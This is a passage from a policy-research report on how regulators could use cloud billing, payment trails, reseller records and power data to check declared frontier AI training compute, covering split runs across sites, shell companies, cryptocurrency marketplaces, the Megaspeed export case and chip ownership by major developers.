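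Nobody appears to have published a count of customers this size. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, enough for at most about 14,700 clusters of 1,070. The true number must be far lower, since some clusters are hundreds of times larger. If a tenth of the stock were in clusters of this size, there would be about 1,500, and many would be serving users or ranking videos.

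For example, the threshold would flag Marin, an open research project with ten full-time staff. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), the project began a roughly three-month run in August 2026 to train a language model on 18 trillion tokens. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, reports that the run uses 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each and will take about 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a quarter of the European threshold.

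But the algorithms use theoretical operations, which assume that the chips always run at full speed. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives the run's utilisation as 21.5%, so its theoretical total is about 1.3×10²⁵ operations and its theoretical speed is about 1.6×10¹⁸ operations a second. Marin would exceed R even at the level calculated for 10²⁶ FLOP, and its theoretical total would exceed the European threshold. An inspector could clear it quickly because the project publishes its code, data and progress, but most companies don't publish these.

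The revoked US executive order set a much higher threshold for reporting a cluster. Ansari notes that the cluster had to exceed 10²⁰ operations a second and have a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. The compute threshold is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, nearly a hundred times R. At full speed, such a cluster could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days, so a report might arrive after the training had finished.

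An examiner could keep the low threshold without inspecting every customer it flags. The examiner could rank flagged customers by how soon they could reach the legal threshold and start with those that could do so within a few months. A customer that barely reaches R would need three years at full speed, or seven and a half years at 40% utilisation, so inspecting it is not urgent.

### How many providers could host a run

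Whether fewer than ten providers can run frontier training depends on the size of the run. Seferis and Fist give the typical length of a run as about 100 days. At 40% utilisation, these are the numbers of H100s needed to finish in that time:

| Training compute | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 |

The assumption is plausible for 10²⁷ FLOP, because the largest data centres had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It is probably wrong for the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Nscale, which is far smaller than Amazon or Microsoft, rented more than 2,000 B200s to one ByteDance subsidiary. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 of those chips could reach that threshold in about two months.

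No direct count of capable providers seems to exist. An Epoch AI dataset lists more than 500 large AI clusters, but one company can own many of them, and some aren't for rent. Some hosts aren't commercial clouds. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in the EU.

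The number of providers in a reporting scheme affects how much of a buyer's usage an examiner can see. If only the ten largest providers reported, a buyer could also use many others, and the examiner would see only part of the total. Seferis and Fist say the precise number isn't significant, which is true for the calculation, since a central body can add up reports from fifty providers as easily as from ten.

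### Training across distant sites

Training normally requires fast links between all the chips. In data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data, and the groups exchange corrections after every step. For a large model, these corrections are far too much data to send over an ordinary internet connection.

Low-communication training reduces the traffic. In DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps, and then the sites average their changes. Later versions also compress those changes. Seferis and Fist, drawing on tests with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, doubted that the method would work at frontier scale. Their evidence included *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), which describes training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips that worked alone for about 67 minutes at a time.

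Researchers have since trained much larger models this way:

| Run or method | Year | Parameters | How the computers were connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites over the internet |
| DiLoCoX | 2025 | 107 billion | Clusters on a network of 1 gigabit a second |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 contributors at a time over the internet |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions, at 2 to 5 gigabits a second |
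| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips |

DiLoCoX is the largest of these by parameters. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that clusters on a slow network could pretrain a model of that size. Covenant-72B is more informative because its developers trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens and tested the result. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) found that the model performed about as well as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 4.8×10²³ FLOP, or about a twentieth of the European threshold.

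Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousand times less compute than frontier models, but that their compute was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If the compute used by Covenant-72B's successors grew twentyfold a year, one would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about spring 2027. This projection is uncertain because the trend began with very small runs in 2020, and Pluralis-8B, released after Covenant-72B, used only about 2.6×10²² FLOP.

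For a check on cloud records, a company with enough money to rent a few medium-sized clusters is a bigger concern than volunteers with consumer chips. The clusters would have better chips and faster connections, and a run split between a few sites loses less quality than one split between many. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has about the same effect on the model as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5, and that the loss grows with the number of sites. A developer who splits a run therefore has to use more compute to get the same model, which takes the total further past the threshold.

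### Adding up sites under the US threshold

Adding up the chips at several sites can greatly reduce the estimated time a training run would take. For example, the threshold in the US export rule of November 2026 is equivalent to about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a site with that many chips would take about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Five such sites would take about 77 days if they could train together with no loss of speed.

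Real sites would lose some time. In the Covenant-72B run, contributors trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so they spent about 94.5% of the time training. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pluralis-8B run was 63% as efficient as a single H100 cluster. The table applies both figures to sites at the US limit.

| Sites | H100s | Days with no loss | Days at 94.5% | Days at 63% |
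|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,516 | 193 | 204 | 306 |
| 5 | 3,790 | 77 | 82 | 123 |
| 10 | 7,580 | 39 | 41 | 61 |

All of these are well within 18 months. The estimates are rough because both runs used much less computing power per contributor. A faster site would finish each round of training sooner and might spend a larger share of its time exchanging results.

The rule does count "linked data centres" together, and Morrison Foerster says these can include sites joined by digital links. A clear example is a pair of data centres 83 km apart that the cloud company WhiteFiber joined into one logical cluster, according to *Scale-across AI*, a case study by the supplier DriveNets. It is less clear whether five independent data centres would count as linked if their only connection was a customer's training job. The customer would have created that link, and each operator might know only about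 its own site.

A declaration check that applies a separate limit to each site could miss a training run split across several sites. The examiner has to add up each buyer's computing across all sites, whether or not the operators have linked those sites.

### Traces of a split run

When a training run continues on a new account, most of the model's training state must be moved there for training to continue smoothly. Wojdyla gives the full state as 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up, which is 1.6 terabytes for Northlake's 100-billion-parameter model. A transfer of that size just as one account's heavy use ends and another's begins would be good evidence that both accounts were used to train the same model.

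Parallel jobs leave a trace throughout the run because they have to exchange data. Qi and colleagues calculate that three clusters training a 100-billion-parameter model would exchange about 533 gigabytes each time they combined their results. If they did this every 500 steps, at one second per step, they would exchange data about every eight minutes. Sending that much data at 1 gigabit a second would take more than an hour, so the clusters would have to compress it at least tenfold.

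In the Covenant-72B training run, contributors exchanged results once every 30 steps instead of after every step, and compression made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. Together, these changes cut traffic about 4,400-fold. Each contributor uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round, or roughly 135 gigabytes a day.

Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold, D, a "few orders of magnitude" below the expected traffic. Three orders of magnitude would leave D too high to catch these uploads, while four would be enough. But a company that copies its backups to another cloud could easily send 135 gigabytes a day, so a threshold that low would also flag a lot of ordinary traffic.

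Seferis and Fist also expect regular bursts of traffic to reveal a split run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) agrees that data volumes and IP addresses might reveal one, but warns that developers can obscure the pattern and that detection will be difficult unless providers share information. Newer methods may also smooth out the bursts for ordinary technical reasons. Decoupled DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, sends data while the chips keep training. In a simulation with eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for the conventional method (Douillard, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, 2026). At a steady rate, that is still about 9 terabytes a day.

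Traffic between cloud providers may pass through a separate storage company. Covenant-72B's contributors uploaded their results to online storage run by Cloudflare and downloaded each other's results from there. Each contributor's provider could have seen traffic to Cloudflare, but not who else was reading the files. An examiner who found several heavy users exchanging data with the same storage company would need that company's records to connect them.

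Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if a developer could train a model in parts that exchange almost no data. Researchers have trained some components of small models separately and combined them at the end, but Seferis and Fist know of no test at frontier scale. Detection would also be harder if a developer could split a run into a hundred small jobs instead of ten larger ones. Seferis and Fist suggest that regulators might then need chips that can prove what they have computed. Until such chips are available, an examiner would still have billing evidence, such as accounts that rent the same type of chip over the same weeks and get their money from one source.

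### Comparison with structured bank deposits

The parts of a split training run have to exchange data or hand over a model, which leaves a connection between them. Somebody who splits $45,000 into five deposits leaves no such connection, because each deposit is a complete transaction and nothing needs to pass between them. Delay is also a bigger problem for the developer. Cash stored for years loses only a little value to inflation, but a model that takes three years to train will probably be out of date when it is finished.

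In other ways, the bank's task is easier. It knows the exact amount of each deposit, whereas a cloud provider knows the hours and has to estimate the operations. The law also requires US banks to combine a customer's cash transactions, and the banks have an agency to report them to. Cloud providers have no equivalent duty for training jobs.

The purpose of splitting is also harder to judge for training runs than for cash deposits. Few people have a good reason to make five $9,000 deposits at different branches, but developers have a strong reason to train across several sites, because one site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that companies could build smaller data centres in different grid regions and run them as a single cluster. If this becomes common, heavy traffic between sites will be weak evidence of evasion.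 The examiner would learn more by adding up the sites and checking whether the developer's declaration includes them all.

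## Buyers hidden behind resellers, shell companies and cryptocurrency

A buyer who splits a run between accounts can also hide who controls them. The name on an account may be false, or it may belong to a real company with a hidden owner or to an honest reseller whose customers the cloud provider never sees.

### Accounts in false names

If a customer gives a false name, the provider still has records of the payment card, login addresses and hours of use. The most useful outside record is usually at the bank that issued the card, because the bank had to check the cardholder's identity. If the customer paid in cryptocurrency, the exchange that sold the coins may have made a similar check. The examiner would need legal authority to see the bank's or the exchange's records.

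False names are more practical for small accounts than for large contracts. With eight H100s per account, a buyer would need about 360 accounts to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Anthropic has found much larger networks of fraudulent accounts, but those only sent requests to a model, whereas accounts used to train a model together would have to exchange data with each other.

### Companies with hidden owners

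A shell company has little or no business of its own. Its registration number, tax number and bank account can all be genuine, so the provider's file may be accurate and still not show that the company is acting for someone else.

Ordinary company registers list directors and often shareholders, but a shareholder may be another company in another country. Beneficial-ownership registers are meant to name the people who ultimately own or control the company. Britain's register is public and covers anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes. Five partners with 20% each would not normally appear in it, unless one of them controlled the company in some other way.

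Other registers are harder to use. The EU's highest court ended general public access to European registers in 2022. Anti-money-laundering authorities can still search them, and journalists and some others can apply for access. An AI regulator, though, might need a new law or another agency's help. Singapore's register of controllers isn't public. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the federal government.

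The company's bank should also have asked who owns it. But a company that lied to the register may have told its bank the same lie, so a match between the two records is weak evidence of who the owner is. The bank's payment records are more independent, because they show who put money into the company and who took it out.

### Resellers and exchanges

Some resellers give each customer a separate account with the cloud provider. Others rent servers in their own name and resell the hours. The provider then sees one large customer and can't tell from the bill whether a hundred firms shared the chips or one firm used them all. The reseller's contracts, invoices and server logs would show which.

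A reseller pools its customers' money, as a cryptocurrency exchange does, but computing is easier to attribute to a customer than coins are. A server runs work for a particular customer at a particular time, and the reseller has to know which customer to bill.

An examiner can also check the reseller's logs against the provider's. The hours the reseller sold on each server shouldn't exceed the hours the provider supplied, and a large shortfall may mean the reseller left a customer out of its logs. The provider's network readings could show that servers listed under ten customers were working on one job. If the reseller recorded one customer's hours under another, the totals would still match, so the examiner would have to compare the invoices with the payments too.

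Some intermediaries pose as ordinary customers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, describes offshore cryptocurrency exchanges that open accounts at licensed exchanges as if they were retail customers (FATF, 2026). They trade far more than a retail customer would, although they account for only a marginal share of the licensed exchange's business. A cloud provider could look for similar signs, such as a supposed start-up that runs dozens of unrelated jobs for users in different companies.

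### Tracing three companies back to one funder

In this invented example, three small companies called Alder, Birch and Cedar each rent 400,000 H100-hours a month from a reseller, Skerry Compute, at $3 an hour. Together they use 7.2 million hours in six months, enough for just over 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. A fund called Harbour sends each company the money for the rent. The examiner starts at the cloud provider and traces one month's payments backwards.

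1. The provider received $5.4 million from Skerry. This link is certain, but it identifies only the reseller.
2. Skerry's bank account had received $7.2 million from other customers and then $3.6 million from the three companies. Skerry also buys from a second provider. The three companies' share of the $5.4 million is zero under first in, first out, $3.6 million under last in, first out, and $1.8 million under the haircut rule.
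3. Skerry's server logs show that all three companies used this provider's chips, for 1.2 million hours in total. The examiner no longer needs a rule for dividing the money.
4. Alder had $20,000 in the bank when Harbour sent it $1.2 million. Two days later it paid Skerry $1.2 million. At least $1.18 million of that came from Harbour under any rule. Birch's account shows the same pattern.
5. Cedar has a real business. It had $1.2 million from its own sales when Harbour's $1.2 million arrived, and it then paid $1.2 million to Skerry and $1.2 million in wages. Harbour may have paid for all of Cedar's computing or none of it.

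A source must have contributed at least the payment minus all the other money in the account. This minimum is nearly the whole payment for Alder and Birch, but zero for Cedar. An examiner can report it without choosing a tracing rule.

Alder and Birch together used only 4.8 million hours, or about 0.68×10²⁵ FLOP, so Harbour's companies pass the threshold only if Cedar is included. Whether to include it shouldn't depend on an accounting convention. The examiner could check whether Cedar's servers exchanged data with the other two companies' servers, or whether the same people had administrator access to all three. This evidence would also help show whether there was a single buyer, since Harbour could be an investor in three independent companies.

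### How widely countries enforce the travel rule

If Harbour had sent cryptocurrency, the examiner could ask the exchange where Alder turned it into dollars to identify the sender. The travel rule is meant to ensure that the exchange knows. It requires exchanges and similar firms to obtain information about the sender and recipient of a transfer, keep it, and pass it to the next firm immediately and securely. FATF extended the rule from its standards for bank payments to cryptocurrency in 2019.

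In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed legislation for the rule, up from 73% the year before, and 11 more were working on it. But 55 of the 91 had not yet enforced it by issuing findings or directives to firms or taking other supervisory action. That is 60%, although the review's summary gives the share as "almost half".

Even these figures are probably too favorable, because governments reported on themselves and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network didn't answer the survey. In FATF's formal assessments, only 43 of 149 jurisdictions fully or mostly met the criterion that includes the travel rule. That criterion also covers other preventive measures, and assessments can lag behind new laws, so compliance with the travel rule alone may be higher.

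The rule also doesn't cover transfers between wallets that people control themselves, because no firm is involved. If Harbour paid Alder this way, the ledger would show the transfer, but nobody would be required to record Harbour's name. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such transfers, 58 rated it high.

### A travel rule for computing

An equivalent rule for computing would require every reseller to verify its customers and pass on their names, owners and GPU-hours. A customer that resold the hours would have to do the same, so the information would reach the top of the chain however many resellers there were.

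Resellers would have good reason to object to giving a provider their customer lists, because the provider could approach those customers directly and offer a lower price. Resellers could instead report to a public body, or send the provider coded identities that only an examiner could read.

The rule would also need a minimum purchase size. If the minimum were 10,000 GPU-hours a month, a buyer could split 7 million hours a year across about 60 accounts and keep each one below it. Resellers would therefore also have to look for connections between customers just under the minimum.

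Resellers in countries without the rule would be a problem, as offshore exchanges are in finance. About a third of the jurisdictions that license or register crypto firms (39 of 114) extend the requirement to some firms based elsewhere. Cloud providers supply the resellers, so they could refuse to sell to any that didn't pass on the information, wherever they were based. If the largest providers' home countries required this, the rule could reach foreign resellers through their contracts, although resellers could still turn to smaller providers elsewhere.

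The US export rule of November 2026 partly addresses the problem of buyers hidden behind resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the rule to computing that a data centre supplies "directly or indirectly" to the targeted companies, so an operator that sells through resellers has a reason to ask who the resellers' customers are.

### Marketplaces that take cryptocurrency

People and companies rent out their chips to strangers on some online marketplaces, several of which accept cryptocurrency. Vast.ai lists machines owned by anyone from hobbyists to data centres, and renters can pay by card or cryptocurrency. Akash Network was designed to match renters and owners through a public blockchain, so a renter needs a cryptocurrency wallet but may not have to verify their name.

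A system like Akash's hides the customer's identity, but anyone can look up which address rented a machine and at what price, details that a conventional cloud keeps private. An examiner could add up an address's rentals without permission, then trace the money that funded them. The common-input rule wouldn't help group the addresses, because on this kind of blockchain each address has its own balance and can pay alone.

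The size of these marketplaces is hard to establish, and no reliable count for late 2026 seems to be available. Akash had only several hundred GPUs in 2024. Vast.ai has advertised more than 10,000, including many gaming cards that are much slower than an H100. Owners can also list chips that don't exist, and in April 2024 another marketplace, io.net, had many fake GPUs on its network.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $19 million at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour. Marketplace machines often have eight chips or fewer and are spread over many sites, so the buyer would have to use low-communication training. If the run matched the 63% efficiency of the Pluralis-8B run, finishing in 100 days would take about 4,600 H100s and cost about $30 million.

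A buyer probably couldn't get that many suitable chips from an open marketplace today. The closest precedent is Covenant-72B, whose contributors earned cryptocurrency for supplying their computers, and it used only about a twentieth of the compute. Trying to rent thousands of H100s at once would also push up prices, and other customers would notice the shortage.

A buyer with $19 million in cryptocurrency has easier options. A specialist cloud company with a few thousand connected H100s might accept the coins under an ordinary contract. The buyer could also sell the coins for dollars and pay from a shell company's bank account. The cryptocurrency would obscure the source of the money, but the provider would still have a complete record of the GPU hours used.

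If software runs a marketplace, it may also be unclear who has to answer an examiner's questions. FATF has had this problem with decentralised finance, which provides financial services through programs on a blockchain. FATF's standards apply only if somebody controls the service. In the 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any decentralised finance service in their territory that fell under the standards, and only two had licensed or registered one. A chip marketplace is a little easier to regulate because the chips are in buildings, and examiners can probably identify the owners of the largest groups of chips.

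### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The case concerns export controls rather than training declarations, but it shows how far company and payment records can identify the real buyer in a large purchase of computing.

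Those records identify Megaspeed's legal owner. According to Thairath Online, a Chinese gaming company sold the business to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, which sold it on in November 2023 to a Singaporean shell company. The shell company's owner is now Megaspeed's chief executive, and the Singapore register lists him as the sole director. When The Straits Times visited his address in October 2025, a family member said he didn't live there, and Megaspeed's office showed no signs of activity. None of this establishes whether somebody else controls the company.

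The evidence about one of Megaspeed's funders, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is clearer. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) summarises corporate records linking Apex, through a Cayman Islands company, to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex signed a services agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, and the records show a prepayment of up to about $474 million that June. The purpose of the prepayment isn't given in the records, but an unnamed source close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that it was for renting AI computing.

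Apex also secured its money with a claim on equipment belonging to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Cheong and Liang (2026) reported the connection between the two groups in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Lenders usually register such claims, because an unregistered one may be worthless if the borrower goes bankrupt. A funder who wants to stay hidden therefore has to give up some protection, so registers of secured loans are a useful place for an examiner to look.

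Later reporting gives much larger sums. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of internal records that found about $13.3 billion in deals in 2024 and 2025, including billions in refundable deposits from Apex. This total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so dividing it by an hourly price would not give a meaningful estimate of GPU-hours. The records also include about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, which an examiner could easily mistake for sales to outside customers.

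Where all the chips went is still disputed. Thairath Online cites customs data showing that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips. According to a Bloomberg headline quoted in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when checking its data centres. Such a gap is a good reason to look for the other chips, but it doesn't show that they went to China. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

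ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that US investigators also requested Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, and US and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site inspection.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to its Entity List. Exports to them require a licence, which the government will normally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but its rule doesn't state that any diversion occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will contest the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

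The US criminal investigation into Megaspeed is still open, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore is also investigating whether the company broke its laws. Singapore's prime minister said the authorities had questioned Megaspeed's former chief executive and released her because they found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

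Even proof that Alibaba paid for computing in Southeast Asia wouldn't prove smuggling, because US export rules largely didn't restrict remote rental until November 2026. To show that Alibaba trained a large model there, an examiner would also need Megaspeed's GPU-hours for each customer and some evidence of what the jobs were. None of the published records appear to include them.

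## Training that leaves no payment to trace

In the Megaspeed case, money moved between companies and left records that investigators could find. A developer that trains a model on its own chips doesn't pay anyone for the computing time. Other developers rent chips but pay a fixed sum regardless of use, or pay in shares instead of money. The more common these arrangements are, the less frontier training the check can cover.

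### Who owns the leading developers' chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five large US developers used at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100 equivalents, based on each chip's peak 8-bit speed. The shares in the table are calculated from its central estimates.

| Developer | H100 equivalents (90% range) | Share of the five | Main owner of the chips |
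|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | 28% | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | 26% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | 19% | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | 16% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70) | 10% | The company itself, now part of SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity and together account for about 48% of the computing these five developers use, so cloud records could cover roughly half of it. The share of training covered may differ, because the estimates also include research and serving users. The estimates leave out Chinese developers.

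Google and Meta own most of the computing capacity they use, but an examiner could still check the parts they rent. SpaceX now rents capacity to Google and Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has signed deals to rent from cloud companies.

Google also sells cloud computing, so it presumably has detailed usage records for its own AI laboratory. But because Google is both the provider and the developer, it can move chips between the laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers without paying anyone. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is wide mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. The range for SpaceXAI is much narrower, which suggests that sharing chips within a company makes their use harder to estimate than owning them does.

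### Records of owned chips

A company that buys 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP every month at 40% utilisation. The purchase shows the company's computing capacity, but not whether it trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or served users. Other records can provide some of that information.

| Record | Who has a copy | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | The developer | Which job used which chips, and for how long | The developer controls them |
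| Chip purchases | The developer and the seller | The most computing the chips could have done | They don't show use |
| Power bills | The developer and the electricity company | Roughly how busy the site was | They combine all the jobs on the site |
| Audited accounts | The developer and its auditor | Total spending on computing | They don't list individual runs |

Job logs have the detail an examiner wants, but no outside party has a commercial reason to keep an accurate copy. Sellers and electricity companies are more independent, but they record hardware sales and power use, not training runs. A cloud provider's usage records are unusual in being both detailed and outside the developer's direct control.

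Power bills can rule out some runs. Epoch AI puts the power draw of an H100 at about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the other computing equipment. At that rate, the 7 million GPU-hours needed for 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation would take about 10 gigawatt-hours, before cooling. Even at full 8-bit speed, the run would need about 2 gigawatt-hours. A site that used much less than that almost certainly didn't do the run. Higher use doesn't prove that a site did, since even 50 gigawatt-hours could all have gone to serving users.

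Epoch AI has also compared estimates of computing capacity based on spending with estimates based on power. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the spending estimate was 1.64 million H100 equivalents and the power estimate was 1.74 million. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate was about 32% higher than the power estimate. Anthropic's figures fit less well. It reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year, and OpenAI's estimate of a competitor may be wrong. An examiner who treated every such gap as evidence of hidden training would accuse many honest companies.

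### Capacity contracts

Large developers that rent computing capacity often commit to paying for it years ahead. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a later amendment to the filing put all of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion.

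Sean notes that money changes hands only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so payments under these contracts still show roughly how many chips Anthropic had available. The payments would be the same whether the chips trained a model, answered users' questions or sat idle. The examiner therefore has to rely on the provider's usage records, and usually needs the developer's logs to learn what each job was for.

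Anthropic's logs are probably better than any cloud provider's, because each provider has a record of only its own part of the work and only Anthropic can readily see the whole. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software the company built to decide which work runs on which chips across its clouds.

The company is also moving some of its computing away from the clouds. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease capacity in data centres that outside partners build and manage, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The partners should know how much power each site uses and how many chips it holds. Whether they will also record chip-hours, as a cloud company does, probably depends on the leases, since partners that charge a fixed rent have less reason to.

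### Microsoft's credits to OpenAI

A cloud credit is an allowance that a customer can spend only on the provider's services. If a provider gives credits in return for shares, the developer gets computing without a bank transfer.

Microsoft's support for OpenAI began with discounted computing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that it had hoped to gain marketing benefits, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Three deals followed, each with a technology part and an investment part. Quartz (2026) puts them at $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

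In November 2023, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the $10 billion. A significant part was to come as cloud computing, in instalments. An investigator who followed only bank transfers would have missed that part. Treating the full $10 billion as computing already used would have greatly overstated how much OpenAI had used.

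The usage records should have survived, since Microsoft needed to know how much of the allowance remained. An invented example shows why an examiner should start with them. Suppose a provider gives Northlake Labs $24 million in credits in exchange for shares and charges it a favorable rate of $1.50 per H100-hour.

1. Northlake's bank statements show no payment to the provider.
2. The provider's credit records show the balance falling from $24 million to zero.
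3. Its usage records show 16 million GPU-hours, or about 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation.
4. An examiner without the usage records divides $24 million by October's market price of $2.74. This gives 8.8 million hours and 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, about half the true figure.

The FTC, the US competition regulator, found that AI developers got large amounts of computing from their cloud partners at discounted rates. The value of the credits also does not show how much training they paid for. According to the FTC staff report of January 2025, developers could spend the committed funds on training, serving users or storage.

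The same report describes "circular spending", in which a cloud provider invests in a developer that must spend much of the money on the provider's cloud. If the investment is in cash, the payments do appear in bank records, but tracing them backwards leads from the provider to the developer and back to the provider. Anti-laundering software might flag this cycle, although the arrangement is lawful and both companies may have announced it.

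Circular spending also makes the provider a less independent source of evidence. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft held about 27% of the company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft would therefore lose money if a regulator delayed an important OpenAI model. It also has a reason to keep its records accurate, because they support the revenue it reports to investors. Even so, an examiner should probably ask for the original usage data rather than the provider's summary.

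Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, proposes that cloud companies disclose how much of their revenue comes from businesses they have invested in. Lee worries that circular deals exaggerate demand for computing. The disclosure would also help an examiner see which providers have a stake in their customers, but it would not show how many hours of computing those customers used.

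A provider can also take shares in exchange for access to a cluster, with no credit balance. The contract and usage records are then essential, because the value of the shares is a poor guide to how much computing the provider supplied. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, for example, was worth about ten times the roughly $13 billion it had invested.

### State-owned clusters

Governments can train models on machines they own and pay for from a general budget. Epoch AI mentions the US national laboratories, which run large GPU clusters for scientific work, including machine learning. A public laboratory usually awards researchers computing hours instead of billing them. An examiner could look at the award, the cluster's job logs and the state's contract for buying the chips.

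Those records may be nearly as good as a cloud provider's for a civilian cluster, but the government may keep all of them secret for a military one, and a regulator is unlikely to have the power to demand them. This gap is probably smaller than readers would expect from the phrase "sovereign AI", because Epoch AI finds that companies own most of the projects called that.

### Payment records among other checks

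*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm that the developer used declared computing as claimed and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing. It proposes six layers of evidence: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

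None of the six layers relies on a cloud provider's bills. Baker and colleagues wanted methods that would work even against a state determined to cheat, which could order its cloud companies to falsify their books. A domestic regulator checking a private company has a less powerful opponent and can accept weaker evidence.

Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms, counts billing records among those usable now, and cites Heim and colleagues, who describe using this data as "highly feasible". But these records don't cover computing on a developer's own premises, where several of the other methods would be most useful.

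| Check | What it could show that payments can't | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | What software ran on the chip | Needs research before it can cover large training runs |
| Operation counters on chips | How many operations the chips performed, whoever owned them | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared job | Needs research and new devices |
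| Power monitoring | Whether owned chips were busy | Usable now for rough detection |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a run followed the declared procedure | A proposal, with a working version perhaps three years away |
| Site inspection | How many chips are in a building | Usable now, but slow and labour-intensive |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know about hidden sites or false logs | Could start soon, but effectiveness is uncertain |

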